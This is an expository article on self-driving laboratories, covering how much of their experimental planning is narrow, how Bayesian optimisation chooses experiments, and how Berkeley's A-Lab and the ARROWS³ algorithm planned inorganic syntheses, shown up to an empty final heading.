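# Self-driving laboratories and how narrow their experimental planning is

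## What a self-driving laboratory does and what would make its planning narrow

A self-driving laboratory combines robots and measuring instruments with software that uses the results of earlier experiments to choose the next ones. Researchers use these laboratories to look for better catalysts, battery electrolytes, solar-cell films and drug candidates. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides such a laboratory into automated instruments, the AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that schedules the work and manages the data.

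The term "self-driving laboratory" is an analogy with self-driving vehicles, and it doesn't specify how much of the scientific planning the software does. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, defines a self-driving laboratory as one that selects, runs and analyses physical experiments "within a defined experimental domain". Someone has to define that domain, and it matters a good deal who does so and how tightly.

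### One turn of the loop

A reaction with two adjustable settings is enough to show the cycle. Tobias and Wahab (2025), in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, date the first published system for optimising a chemical reaction to 1988. A robotic arm moved the materials, and a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light a sample absorbs, followed the reaction between phosphotungstic acid and various drug molecules. The system could change the quantity of acid or the reaction time to raise the yield, which is the share of the possible product that the reaction delivers.

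In a hypothetical example, such a system begins with a small dose of acid and a reaction time of ten minutes. The robot mixes the sample, waits and passes it to the instrument, and the software converts the absorbance into a yield of 40%. A second trial at twenty minutes gives 55%, and a third with ten minutes and more acid gives 45%. These results give some reason to expect that time matters more than acid. The software can try thirty minutes next, or it can test a combination for which it has no data, such as a large dose with a long wait. It picks one, the robot runs it, and the cycle repeats.

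The loop is closed when no person chooses the next experiment after each result. A campaign is a series of such experiments towards a stated objective, which here is the yield. The search space is the set of variables and ranges within which the software may choose, here the permitted acid doses and times.

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, give the timings of a complete loop on a task simpler than a reaction, the matching of a dye mixture to a target colour. (Two of the authors work for the company that makes the robot.) The robot dispensed red, yellow and blue food colouring and water into a small well, 250 microlitres in all, and a plate reader measured the absorbance at three wavelengths. In symbols, the task was to

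minimise ‖S(x) − y‖, with x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 250 and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

Here x denotes the four volumes, y the three target absorbances, and S(x) the actual absorbances of mixture x. The planner starts without a formula for S, so learning each value of S(x) requires an experiment in which the robot mixes x and the reader measures it.

Each campaign ran for 48 turns in about four hours without human intervention. Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method of choosing experiments, planned three of the six campaigns. It started with data from 12 random mixtures, then chose 36 more one at a time. Its first campaign matched the target, to within the reader's stated accuracy, on turn 21, but another found no match in 48 turns. A language model chose the mixtures in the other three campaigns, using the same hardware.

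People had already decided nearly everything else. They chose the dyes, prepared the solutions, fixed the total volume and set the targets. They also accepted the three wavelengths that the reader's filters allowed, although two mixtures can match at those wavelengths and differ elsewhere in the spectrum.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation reduces manual work, while autonomy here means adaptive choice. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part I* (Coley, Eyke and Jensen, 2020) compares a toy slot car, which sets its own speed along a fixed track, with a self-driving car in a city. Both succeed in their own surroundings. A robot that tests every compound in a fixed library is highly automated but makes no choices, because the list sets the order of work in advance.

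An algorithm can also choose experiments that people carry out by hand. *Autonomous discovery in the chemical sciences part II* (Coley, Eyke and Jensen, 2020) describes a search for inhibitors of thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme. A genetic algorithm, which generates new candidates from the best of the previous batch, picked compounds from a virtual library of 160,000. Chemists made and tested these compounds by hand over about twenty rounds.

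In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues distinguish autonomous laboratories from established high-throughput ones mainly by how experiments are selected and methods adapted. They also note that researchers often don't count restocking and maintenance as part of a "closed loop". A laboratory described as closed-loop can therefore still need people every day.

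Tobias and Wahab describe a scale by Tom and colleagues that scores the autonomy of a laboratory's hardware and software separately, each from 0 to 3. At software levels 1 and 2, a person sets the search space and a computer selects the experiments within it. At level 3, the computer does both. No laboratory had the top score for both hardware and software when Tobias and Wahab wrote in July 2025, but they give the top software score to IBM's RoboRXN, whose models generated candidate molecules and routes for making them. However, IBM's researchers had decided to look for photoacid generators, compounds that release acid under light, and the scale does not cover that decision.

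Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, object to ranking autonomy on a single scale, because a stronger model, richer control software, longer tasks and access to more consequential equipment can each come without the others. They judge that self-driving laboratories have been shown to be feasible within limits, but not to work reliably unattended in open conditions. Asking who made each decision is more useful for studying planning than giving a laboratory a single grade.

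### From planned trials to language-model agents

The oldest ingredient is the statistical design of experiments, in which the researcher plans a set of trials in advance to separate the effects of several variables. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) begins its history of the field with this method in the 1940s, followed by Merrifield's automated peptide synthesiser in the 1960s. Closed-loop systems appeared in the 1970s and 1980s. A system published in 1982 adjusted its own solvent mixture to separate organic compounds, and the acid-and-drug system followed six years later. Work then declined through the 1990s. By 2007 a chip-sized reactor was tuning its own flow rates and temperature to make cadmium selenide nanoparticles.

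The robot scientist Adam, which tested hypotheses about yeast genes, followed in 2009, and Eve, a system for early drug discovery, followed in 2015. King, who led the work on Adam, credits Eve with the architecture of the modern self-driving laboratory. Systems in the 1980s already used one result to determine the next experiment, so the credit fits Eve's machine learning better than its feedback loop. Robotic optimisers then became more common in materials science. In *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, Brown, Soni and colleagues (2026) list ARES, which ran more than 600 experiments on the growth of carbon nanotubes, and a mobile robot that in 2020 ran 688 experiments in eight days across ten variables and found photocatalysts six times as active as the starting formulations. Two more systems appeared in 2023. Berkeley's A-Lab planned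 and carried out syntheses of inorganic powders, and Coscientist, a language-model agent, planned chemical experiments and ran them through laboratory equipment.

### Five decisions in every campaign

A narrow planner chooses experiments only within a search space and objective that people have fixed. General reasoning uses knowledge from outside the task to change the question, search space, objective, measurement or explanation. A laboratory can contain both, so it is more useful to compare individual decisions than whole laboratories.

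Coley, Eyke and Jensen proposed seven questions for judging how autonomous a discovery is: how broad the goal is, how constrained the search space is, how the system selects experiments, how far it beats an exhaustive search, how the experiments get done, how the results get interpreted, and whether the outcome adds to wider knowledge. Leaving out the questions about efficiency or hardware and adding breakdowns gives five decisions. A narrow method, a general-purpose model or a person could in principle make each of them. The examples below use the acid-and-drug reaction again.

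| Decision | In a campaign to raise the yield | What a narrow method could do | Where general reasoning would enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What question to ask | Is this product worth making? | Rank targets on a list that people drew up | Seeing that a by-product is more useful |
| What search space and objective to use | Vary only acid and time, or solvent too? Yield alone, or purity as well? | Widen or shrink a range by a preset rule | Adding a variable that nobody listed, or replacing a poor objective |
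| Which experiment comes next | More acid, or a longer wait? | Score the possible settings with a statistical model | Ruling out settings on chemical grounds |
| What a measurement shows | Does the absorbance come from the product or an impurity? | Turn the signal into a number by a fixed calibration | Proposing an explanation that the calibration did not allow for |
| What to do when something breaks | Is a sudden low yield real, or did a needle clog? | Repeat or stop when a preset check fails | Finding the cause and judging which earlier results still stand |

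Narrow methods have succeeded mostly at choosing the next experiment. Coley and colleagues applied their questions to fourteen systems in 2020 and thought the field had excelled at experiment selection. The goals were mostly narrow, with an expert defining a single number and an algorithm trying to improve it. One system for optimising reactions, by Reizman and colleagues, could vary concentration, temperature, time and a choice of eight catalysts. Ada, a laboratory for thin films, could vary two things, the proportion of a dopant and the heating time. The survey predates the language-model agents, so it doesn't show how much they have changed the field.

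The question and the objective are harder to define. Brown and colleagues, who build these laboratories, call defining a suitable research problem arguably the most significant challenge in designing one, and they leave the choice of problem to "the creative practitioner". Canty and colleagues report that successful demonstrations needed clear constraints and a robust reward structure. An algorithm cannot act on an aim such as "optimize for sustainability" until somebody translates it into a quantity the laboratory can obtain, such as toxicity scores, waste or cost, and each translation raises disputes about what to count.

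In their 2020 survey, Coley and colleagues thought that interpreting results rarely stood in the way of autonomy, except in work that makes a new substance and then has to identify it. This is a large exception for anyone who hopes these laboratories will invent materials.

Tobias and Wahab define the level of most current self-driving laboratories as one where people intervene only for anomalies, but that still leaves people a great deal of bench work. Chen and colleagues write that spills and equipment malfunctions typically cause catastrophic failure or require a person, because the planning software cannot perceive the problem and the robot controller cannot reason about it. They are arguing for their own rival design, so it would be useful to have other evidence on how often this happens.

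### Why it matters whether narrow planning is enough

Some AI safety plans call for building an AI that is highly capable in one domain, such as chemistry or materials, but lacks the broad competence with people, computers and institutions that would make it dangerous. These plans are most valuable if the restricted AI can still invent important physical technology. Self-driving laboratories are relevant because they already run on software that plans physical research, often with very little knowledge of anything else.

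A domain-restricted AI can be broader than an optimiser that adjusts two settings. It might know all of chemistry and be free to change the search space for chemical reasons. So when a campaign needs knowledge from outside its task, the kind of knowledge matters. Recognising that a solvent was forgotten requires chemistry, dealing with a blocked needle requires some understanding of laboratory machinery, and judging which invention would be worth having may require knowledge of the wider world.

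The record can be read as showing that narrow planners are enough. Coley and colleagues observe that standard numerical routines can explore a search space adequately once an expert can name a narrow range of promising conditions. King argues that a scientific problem is restricted in scope, so a system working on it mainly needs the direct scientific context, and that nature, unlike a business rival, does not try to deceive. If this is right, a domain-restricted AI might make important discoveries. However, King is not writing about restriction as a safety measure, and the same survey lists things people still do better, including tacit experimental understanding and a sense of which questions are important.

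The record may instead show that the loop needs general reasoning. In that case, the important step in an invention often falls outside the first search space: somebody drops the original objective, distrusts an instrument or recognises an odd result as the real discovery. A planner confined to the original variables cannot take that step, however efficiently it searches. Restricting the planner would then remove some of the capability that made the AI worth building, and how much would depend on how far the missing knowledge was from chemistry.

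Narrow systems may also work because people supply the generality. According to Coley and colleagues, in virtually every case of computer-assisted discovery the real search space is much larger than the part the platform may explore, and this restriction is one way to put expert knowledge into the search. The operators have assumed that a good answer lies inside the part they allow it to explore. Lee and colleagues likewise say that the first generation of these laboratories often relied on features and rules of thumb that people worked out by hand.

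People can still do a considerable share of the work after a campaign has begun. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) cites a recent closed-loop catalysis campaign in which human reasoning took 34.7 person-hours over 160 experiments, or about 13 minutes each. It compares this with about one hour of reasoning by an agent, at twice the experimental throughput, so software may be able to take over part of that work. It is unclear from the totals which of the five decisions took up people's time, and that matters more here than the saving. If people were mostly choosing the next experiment, a better optimiser might replace them. If they were reframing the search or explaining strange results, the campaign's success would be poor evidence of what a narrow planner could do alone, and a restricted AI that replaced the planner would still need those people.

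## How an optimiser chooses the next experiment

Self-driving laboratories most often pick their next experiment by Bayesian optimisation, according to *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025). It suits experiments where each trial takes hours or uses costly material, which limits a laboratory to a few hundred trials. Frazier (2018), in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization*, traces the method to work by Kushner in 1964 and by Močkus in the 1970s. The method treats the experiment as a black box that takes in settings and returns a measured number, with no formula connecting the two.

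A campaign runs as follows:

1. The laboratory runs a few initial experiments spread across the search space.
2. The software fits a surrogate model to all the results so far. For any permitted settings, the model gives a predicted outcome and an uncertainty.
3. An acquisition function turns each prediction and its uncertainty into a score, and the software selects the settings with the highest score.
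4. The robot runs that experiment, and the software adds the result to the data and goes back to step 2, until the campaign reaches its target or uses up its budget.

Choosing the first experiments requires no reasoning about the reaction. Qin and colleagues began their dye-mixing campaigns with random mixtures. Other laboratories use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each variable's range into as many intervals as there are experiments and takes one value from each interval, so that the experiments cover every part of the range.

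### Predicting results that nobody has measured

The surrogate model is usually a Gaussian process. Before any data arrive, it gives the outcome at every setting a normal distribution with mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀. Its kernel is a rule for how strongly the outcomes at two settings correlate. The correlation is strong when the settings are close together and falls to almost nothing as they get further apart.

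With a single result the arithmetic is short. If the laboratory measures an outcome y without noise, and r is the correlation between the tested setting and some other setting, the prediction for that other setting becomes

m = m₀ + r(y − m₀), with s = s₀√(1 − r²).

Suppose the software is planning the acid-and-drug reaction and initially predicts a yield of 40 ± 15% at every reaction time. The first trial, at twenty minutes, gives 55%. If yields at times five minutes apart have a correlation of 0.8, the model now predicts 52 ± 9% at twenty-five minutes. At thirty minutes the correlation falls to 0.41 and the prediction is 46 ± 14%. At an hour the correlation is almost zero, so the prediction is still 40 ± 15%. With more results, the calculation also accounts for the correlations among the tested settings, but predictions still follow the data near those settings and become more uncertain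 farther away.

The predictions therefore depend heavily on how quickly the correlation falls in the kernel. The software commonly sets this rate by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the results so far most probable. This can go wrong when there are only a few results, and a kernel that assumes too smooth a response produces bad predictions with narrow uncertainties. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on two sets of past materials data in which a planner that combined several rates found the optimum with 40% fewer trials than one that relied on maximum likelihood.

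### Scoring the candidates

The most common acquisition function is expected improvement. Let b be the best result so far. If the next experiment gives a higher result f, the improvement is f − b. If it gives a lower one, the improvement is zero, because the laboratory still has its earlier best. The surrogate model treats f as normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation s, and the average improvement over that distribution is

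EI = (m − b)Φ(z) + sφ(z), with z = (m − b)/s.

Here, z is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction exceeds the best result. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. φ(z) is the height of that variable's bell curve at z, which equals e^(−z²/2)/√(2π). *Funneled Bayesian Optimization for Design, Tuning and Control of Autonomous Systems* (2016) gives the same formula with the signs reversed, for a quantity to be minimised.

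The formula follows from writing f as m + su, where u is a standard normal variable. The experiment then beats b whenever u is greater than −z. Integrating (m − b + su)φ(u) from −z to infinity gives (m − b)Φ(z) from the constant part and sφ(z) from the part with u.

In a worked example, the best yield so far is 50%. The model predicts 52 ± 2% for candidate A and 45 ± 15% for candidate B.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
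|---|---|---|
| m − b | 2 | −5 |
| s | 2 | 15 |
| z | 1 | −0.33 |
| Φ(z) | 0.841 | 0.369 |
| φ(z) | 0.242 | 0.377 |
| EI, in percentage points | 2.17 | 3.81 |

The method tries B, although its predicted yield is seven points lower. A has an 84% chance of beating the current best and B only a 37% chance, so a rule based only on the probability of improvement would choose A. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) favours also counting the size of the possible gain. A is almost certain to stay below 60%, while B has about a 16% chance of exceeding it. The choice depends on how uncertain the predictions are. If B's prediction were 45 ± 10%, its expected improvement would be 1.98 and the method would test A first.

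The new measurement then changes the scores. If B yields 63%, b rises to 63 and A's expected improvement drops to almost zero, as long as A is too far from B for the result to change A's prediction. If B yields 38%, b stays at 50, the scores near B fall, and A becomes a better choice than B.

Researchers call this balance a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Expected improvement rewards uncertainty only because an uncertain result might be a high one, so exploration in this sense differs from curiosity. A strange result has no value in the formula, even if chemists learn something new from it, unless it also raises the yield or improves predictions for later trials.

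Expected improvement also looks only one experiment ahead. Frazier explains that, given its assumptions, it is the best choice when a single trial remains, and that exact planning over many trials is extremely hard to compute. Another acquisition function, the knowledge gradient, scores an experiment by how much it should raise the model's highest prediction anywhere in the search space. A third, entropy search, scores it by how much it should narrow down where the optimum lies. Both can do better than expected improvement when measurements are noisy.

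### Three campaigns and what people fixed

Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020), in *A mobile robotic chemist*, used the method to plan a robot's search for photocatalysts, here mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. The algorithm had to choose each batch of experiments before any results from that batch were available. Even with only three levels for each of the ten variables, there would have been 59,049 combinations. At the robot's pace of 86 experiments a day, testing all of them would have taken nearly two years.

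PoLARIS works with materials at a much smaller scale. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* describes how it makes light-emitting nanoplatelets, sheet-like crystals billionths of a metre thick, from lead-free compounds of up to six elements. Each recipe runs inside a flowing droplet. The system measures the product and feeds the result to machine-learning software, which adjusts the next recipe. The work appeared in *Nature Communications* in May 2026.

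The table sets these two campaigns beside the dye-mixing task.

| Campaign | What the software varied | Experiments and time | Outcome | What people fixed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger and colleagues, photocatalysts | Ten variables | 688 in eight days | Six times the activity of the initial formulations | The aim of producing hydrogen, the ten variables, the initial formulations |
| NC State, PoLARIS | Variables including precursor amounts, temperature and reaction time | 120 in 12 hours | Brighter nanoplatelets, with no figure for the gain | The precursors, the exclusion of lead, brightness as the objective |
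| Qin and colleagues, dyes | Four volumes with a fixed total | 48 in about four hours, per campaign | Average final error of about 0.01 absorbance units, down from above 1 in the random phase | The dyes, the total volume, the target, the wavelengths |

Some of these outcomes are stronger evidence for Bayesian optimisation than others. The sixfold gain in photocatalyst activity is relative to the initial formulations, so it doesn't show what a chemist might have found in the same eight days. NC State calls the PoLARIS product "best-in-class" but doesn't say in its announcement how much brighter it became or which algorithm chose the recipes. The average error in the dye task covers all six campaigns, three of which were planned by a language model.

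The photocatalyst search also began with some chemical thinking. Nessa Carson, an industrial chemist who works on automation, told Chemistry World that screening often starts with "intelligent guesses", and she saw the robot's five initial hypotheses as guesses of this kind. The optimiser identified which of the proposed components helped and which did harm, but had no part in proposing them.

### How many experiments the method saves

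Two ratios measure an optimiser's advantage over a reference strategy. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments the reference strategy needs to reach a given result, divided by the number the optimiser needs. The enhancement factor is the optimiser's best result after a given number of experiments, divided by the reference strategy's best result after the same number. Adesiji and colleagues reviewed 42 studies containing 63 benchmarks and found a median acceleration factor of 6.

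The usual reference strategy is to choose settings at random, and its performance is easy to predict. Let F(y) be the fraction of the search space in which the outcome is below y. The typical best result yₙ after n random experiments then satisfies

F(yₙ)ⁿ = 1/2.

After ten random experiments, the best result is typically in the top 7% of the search space. Random selection needs 69 experiments for an even chance of reaching the top 1%. A planner with an acceleration factor of 6 would need about 12, which saves a lot of time when each experiment takes hours.

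The enhancement factor tends to peak at 10 to 20 experiments per variable. Very early on, the surrogate model has little data. Later, random sampling also begins to find good settings, so the optimiser's lead shrinks. The dye task has three free variables, because the fixed total determines the fourth volume, so its 48 experiments come to 16 per variable. The photocatalyst campaign ran to about 69 per variable. The extra trials may well have improved its final result, but the optimiser's lead over random choice was probably larger earlier in the campaign.

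These benchmarks are weaker evidence about whether a planner could replace a skilled experimenter. Chemists don't choose settings at random, so a sixfold saving over random sampling could be a much smaller saving over a chemist, or none. Most of the benchmarks are also retrospective: the planner picks from a table of experiments that somebody has already run. This avoids the cost of new experiments, but it excludes every setting that the earlier researchers didn't try.

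New physical experiments give better evidence. In one of the studies that Adesiji and colleagues review, Liu and colleagues tested 85 sets of conditions for making perovskite solar-cell films. Bayesian optimisation found four times as many high-performing films as Latin hypercube sampling did. In another, Bai and colleagues searched for a light-driven catalyst made of copper, antimony and sulphur, and the optimiser's best composition was 2.3 times as active as the best from random sampling. Both results support using Bayesian optimisation to search a space that people have defined, but neither study compared it with a method that used chemical knowledge.

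### What the optimiser does not need to know

A basic Bayesian optimiser receives a list of settings and a measured number for each. It would make the same choices if the columns were labelled "variable 1" and "variable 2" instead of "acid" and "time". The same mathematics tunes neural networks and calibrates environmental models, as Frazier points out. The reasons for wanting hydrogen or bright nanoplatelets don't enter the calculations either. Reversing the sign of the brightness objective would make the same software search for the dimmest nanoplatelets, with no indication of an error.

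The success of such a narrow method is fairly strong evidence that choosing the next experiment needs little general reasoning once people have set up the problem well.

Researchers can still build chemical knowledge into the optimiser when they set it up. Unlike temperature, a list of solvents has no natural scale, so there is no obvious way for a kernel to represent which solvents should behave alike. One solution is to describe each solvent by numerical properties. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* includes such chemical descriptors among the aids to choosing a solvent. Researchers can also build an expected trend into the surrogate's starting mean, or rule out combinations they know are impractical. This knowledge helps the optimiser choose experiments, but the optimiser has no way to check whether it is correct.

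People may also have to choose the optimiser. Putz, Teetz and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Machine Learning for Autonomous Enzymatic Reaction Intensification in a Self‐Driving Lab*, built a laboratory that adjusts the conditions of enzyme reactions. They first measured an example reaction under many combinations of acidity, temperature and the concentrations of hydrogen peroxide, salt and an organic solvent. They then interpolated between the measurements and ran more than 10,000 simulated campaigns on the interpolated data to compare planning algorithms. Bayesian optimisation performed better than a genetic algorithm and two other methods. The initial screening had already found good conditions for the example reaction, so the tuned planner could save experiments only on other combinations of enzyme and substrate. The team reports that it worked well on several of these.

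Descriptions of these laboratories can understate how much people decide. *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning* describes a platform that maps the conditions under which molecules in a solution gather into droplets. In its account, people only define the initial search space, but this determines which molecules and conditions the map can contain.

### Where the search goes wrong

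The enzyme study also shows how much the result depends on the objective. Putz and colleagues maximised the reaction rate over the first 60 seconds. The best peroxide concentration by that measure was 8.75 millimolar, although such assays typically use 2. The team acknowledges that peroxide speeds up the reaction but also inactivates the enzyme at high concentrations. A manufacturer who needs the enzyme to last for hours might want far less peroxide. The optimiser's data could not show this, because no experiment ran long enough to measure the damage.

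Optimising for several goals at once causes a related difficulty. *Developing Sustainable Chemistry with AI* describes how its research group first merged goals such as yield and cost into one number, which requires someone to decide how much cost a point of yield is worth. The group later moved to methods that keep the goals separate and can return a set of compromises. A person still has to pick one, and the calculation leaves out any goal that nobody listed, such as low waste toxicity.

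Noise can mislead the search even when the objective is sound. The simplest form of expected improvement sets b to the highest measurement without allowing for noise, but repeated measurements in the enzyme assay varied by about 13% on average. One reading that is high by chance can therefore set b too high and make good candidates look worthless. *Funneled Bayesian Optimization for Design, Tuning and Control of Autonomous Systems* mentions the remedy of setting b to the model's highest predicted value instead.

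The method also has difficulty with many variables. According to Frazier, most successful applications have no more than about 20. If each range has only a low half and a high half, 20 variables make 1,048,576 combinations, and a few hundred experiments leave almost all of them without a nearby result. Adesiji and colleagues found that the acceleration factor, a ratio that compares the optimiser with random sampling, tends to rise with the number of variables. This can happen because good settings usually take up a smaller share of a larger space, which makes random sampling worse too. The optimiser can therefore increase its lead while needing more experiments than the laboratory can run.

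Real experiments often can't be described as a set of settings that produces one number. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter*, survey work on gels, polymers and similar materials, where the same recipe can give different products depending on the order and timing of the steps. Reagents age and instruments drift, so a result from the first day may no longer hold by the last. Some mixtures set into a gel before anyone can measure them, and the standard method has no way to handle an experiment that returns no number. It also assumes that results vary continuously with the settings, but a mixture may change abruptly at the point where an ingredient stops dissolving.

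Researchers have extended the method to handle some of these problems. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* notes that laboratories often simplify experiments to fit the standard form, and proposes an optimiser that can use intermediate measurements to decide what to do next. For instance, a measurement after the first stage might show that a sample is not worth finishing. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe planners that use failed runs to learn which settings to avoid. In these cases, people anticipated a kind of problem and designed the planner to handle it.

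Bounds in the wrong place can do harm that is harder to see. In the enzyme screening, the reaction rate kept rising with peroxide up to about 8.5 millimolar when the other conditions were at their best values. If the researchers had capped peroxide at 2 millimolar, as is usual in such assays, the optimiser would have efficiently found the best conditions below the cap. More trials would have made that result more precise but no closer to the true optimum.

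A best result at the edge of a range suggests that the range may be too narrow, and a preset rule can widen it. The edge can also be a physical limit, as it was for the enzyme, which worked best with no organic solvent. A missing variable usually leaves no such clue. The robot that searched for photocatalysts could drop harmful components, but if the best mixture needed an ingredient that nobody had listed, none of the 688 results would have revealed it.

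## How Berkeley's A-Lab planned its syntheses

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory built the A-Lab to make inorganic powders by mixing solid ingredients and heating them. Its main planning problem is choosing among distinct chemicals. Calcium, for instance, can enter a recipe as an oxide, a hydroxide or a carbonate. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The team has since corrected the count to 36 of 57, with four more compounds inconclusive, and retitled the paper *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

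### Choosing targets from computed energies

The team took its candidates from the Materials Project, a database of material properties that researchers have calculated instead of measuring. The calculations use density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method of estimating the energy of an arrangement of atoms. To judge whether a compound should be stable, the team compared its energy with that of the most stable combination of other compounds containing the same atoms:

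decomposition energy = E(compound) − E(best competing combination).

If the result is negative, the compound should not break down into its competitors, at least at absolute zero, where the calculation applies. The team also accepted compounds with a positive value below 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom, a small margin compared with the scale of thermal energy at room temperature, about 25 meV. It then checked the candidates against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

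Other filters removed compounds that had fewer than three elements, contained radioactive, toxic or very rare elements, or belonged to classes that are awkward to handle, such as sulphides. The team also removed any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in its collection of published syntheses. This left 432 candidates. The A-Lab works in open air, so the next filter removed compounds expected to react with oxygen, carbon dioxide or water vapour at furnace temperatures, which left 146. The researchers chose 58 of these whose ingredients were easy to get.

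Usefulness was not a criterion in any of these steps. The team found no clear correlation between the 58 compounds' calculated decomposition energies and whether they were successfully made. A stable compound can fail to form because the ingredients may turn into something else first.

### First recipes from published chemistry

A recipe in the A-Lab consisted of a temperature and a set of precursors, the powders that supply the elements. Software proposed up to five recipes for each target, using 33,343 synthesis procedures extracted from 24,304 publications. The first recipe combined the most common source of each element. The others were based on published syntheses of similar materials. A model represented each material as a list of numbers learned from published syntheses, and scored the similarity of two materials from −1 to 1 by the cosine of the angle between their lists.

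Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues follow this process for the target MgNi(PO₃)₄ in the supplement to the corrected paper. The first recipe used the most common sources, which were magnesium oxide, nickel oxide and ammonium dihydrogen phosphate. For the second, the software searched 28,598 known materials and picked BaMg₂(PO₄)₂, which had a similarity of 0.901 to the target. Chemists had made this material from barium carbonate, magnesium oxide and diammonium hydrogen phosphate. Since the target contains nickel and no barium, another model replaced the barium carbonate with nickel oxide. The second recipe therefore differed from the first only in its phosphate source.

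The fifth recipe came from a much less similar material, Y₂MoO₆, which had a similarity of 0.425 and shares only oxygen with the target, so none of its precursors carried over. Across all the targets, recipes from closely similar materials worked more often.

The team calls these "natural-language models" because they learned from scientific text, but they were much narrower than a general-purpose language model. They suggested precursors for a given composition.

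Another model predicted the heating temperature from the precursors' melting points and formation energies, the elements in the target and the calculated reaction energies. The team averaged the predictions for a target's five recipes and heated all five samples at that temperature, 900 °C for MgNi(PO₃)₄, so that they could share a furnace. This made the laboratory faster, but the best temperature can differ between recipes for the same target, so some samples may have been heated at an unsuitable one.

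### Making the powder and identifying it

Robots weighed out the powders and mixed them with ethanol and small ceramic balls for nine minutes. They dried the mixture in a crucible and put it in one of four furnaces, each of which could heat eight samples. The furnace warmed slowly to 300 °C, so the phosphates could react before they evaporated, and then heated up to and held the chosen temperature for four hours. After cooling, the robots ground the product and took it to an X-ray instrument for an eight-minute scan. People loaded the supplies, refilled the powders and cleaned the sample holders.

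X-ray diffraction produces a pattern of peaks whose positions depend on the spacing of atoms in a crystal. Software can identify a compound by comparing its peaks with a reference pattern. The A-Lab had no measured patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from the computed structures. Density functional theory tends to overestimate the volume of crystals, which shifts the simulated peaks, so the team trained another set of models to correct the volume. On test structures, this reduced the average volume error from 4.02% to 1.78%.

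For each target, the team trained a neural network on simulated X-ray diffraction patterns of the target and of known compounds made from the same elements. They simulated 200 variations of each structure, with distortions such as strain and impurity peaks. To interpret a new pattern, the software ran 100 versions of the network, each with a random half of certain connections switched off. It took the most common answer and used the share of versions that agreed as its confidence.

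A second program then adjusted the values behind a calculated pattern, such as crystal size and the proportion of each compound, until the pattern fitted the measured one as closely as possible. This procedure, Rietveld refinement, gave the percentage of the target in the powder. People analysed the pattern themselves when the automatic fit was poor.

### How the active-learning rule works

If none of the first recipes gave a product that was more than half target material by weight, an algorithm called ARROWS³ planned the next experiments. Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Autonomous and dynamic precursor selection for solid-state materials synthesis* that a user gives the algorithm the target, the available precursors and the permitted temperatures. It then searches for a set of precursors that avoids reactions that stop before forming the target.

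It relies on two ideas from chemistry. Solid powders mostly react where grains touch, so a mixture of several powders tends to react two compounds at a time. These are pairwise reactions. The other idea is that a reaction tends to go faster when it releases more energy. The energy available for making the target is the driving force:

D = [G(starting powders) − G(target) − G(by-products)] / number of atoms.

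G is the free energy, which determines whether a reaction can proceed by itself at a given temperature. A large positive D is favourable. However, the starting powders often turn into other compounds first, called intermediates, and forming these can use up most of the available energy. The same formula gives the remaining driving force, D′, with the intermediates in place of the starting powders.

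Of two mixtures used to make LiTiOPO₄, the one whose intermediates left more driving force gave a product with more of the desired crystal form. The first mixture began with a driving force of 58 meV per atom, but by 400 °C it had formed intermediates that left 6 meV per atom. At 700 °C, its product contained 17% of the desired form. The second mixture, of lithium oxide, titanium dioxide and phosphorus pentoxide, formed different intermediates that left 24 meV per atom, and its product contained 54% of the desired form.

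In the A-Lab, the procedure after a failure was as follows:

1. The A-Lab repeats the failed recipe at a temperature 300 °C lower, to find the intermediates before they react further. It can then raise the temperature in steps of 100 °C, up to the original value.
2. From the compounds in each product, ARROWS³ works out which pairs must have reacted and at what temperature. It adds these reactions to a database that serves all the targets.
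3. It uses the database to predict which intermediates the untested precursor sets will form, and calculates D′ for each set.
4. It drops any set whose intermediates match those of a set that has already failed, because the two should behave alike from then on.
5. It tests the remaining sets with the largest D′ first, and stops when the product is more than half target or no sets remain.

The fourth step can save many experiments. For CaTiNiP₂O₉, the A-Lab had three sources of calcium, one of titanium, three of nickel and two of phosphate. These make 18 precursor sets, or 72 experiments if each set is tried at four temperatures. The database already recorded that calcium hydroxide turns into calcium oxide below 700 °C, so the hydroxide recipes were redundant and 48 experiments remained. The A-Lab then found that every remaining set led to one of two groups of intermediates. Both had less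 than 40 meV per atom of driving force left and stopped reacting, so the search ended without producing the target. By the end of the 17 days, the database held 88 pairwise reactions, and for some targets such inferences had removed up to 80% of the possible experiments.

The rule's weaknesses follow from its assumptions. If part of the mixture melts, atoms move more freely and more than two compounds can react together. X-ray patterns with many overlapping peaks are also hard to interpret. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues expect the algorithm to be less efficient in these cases but still work. A misread pattern could do more damage than they expect, because the A-Lab might wrongly match two sets of intermediates and discard a recipe that would have worked.

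### One target from first recipe to last

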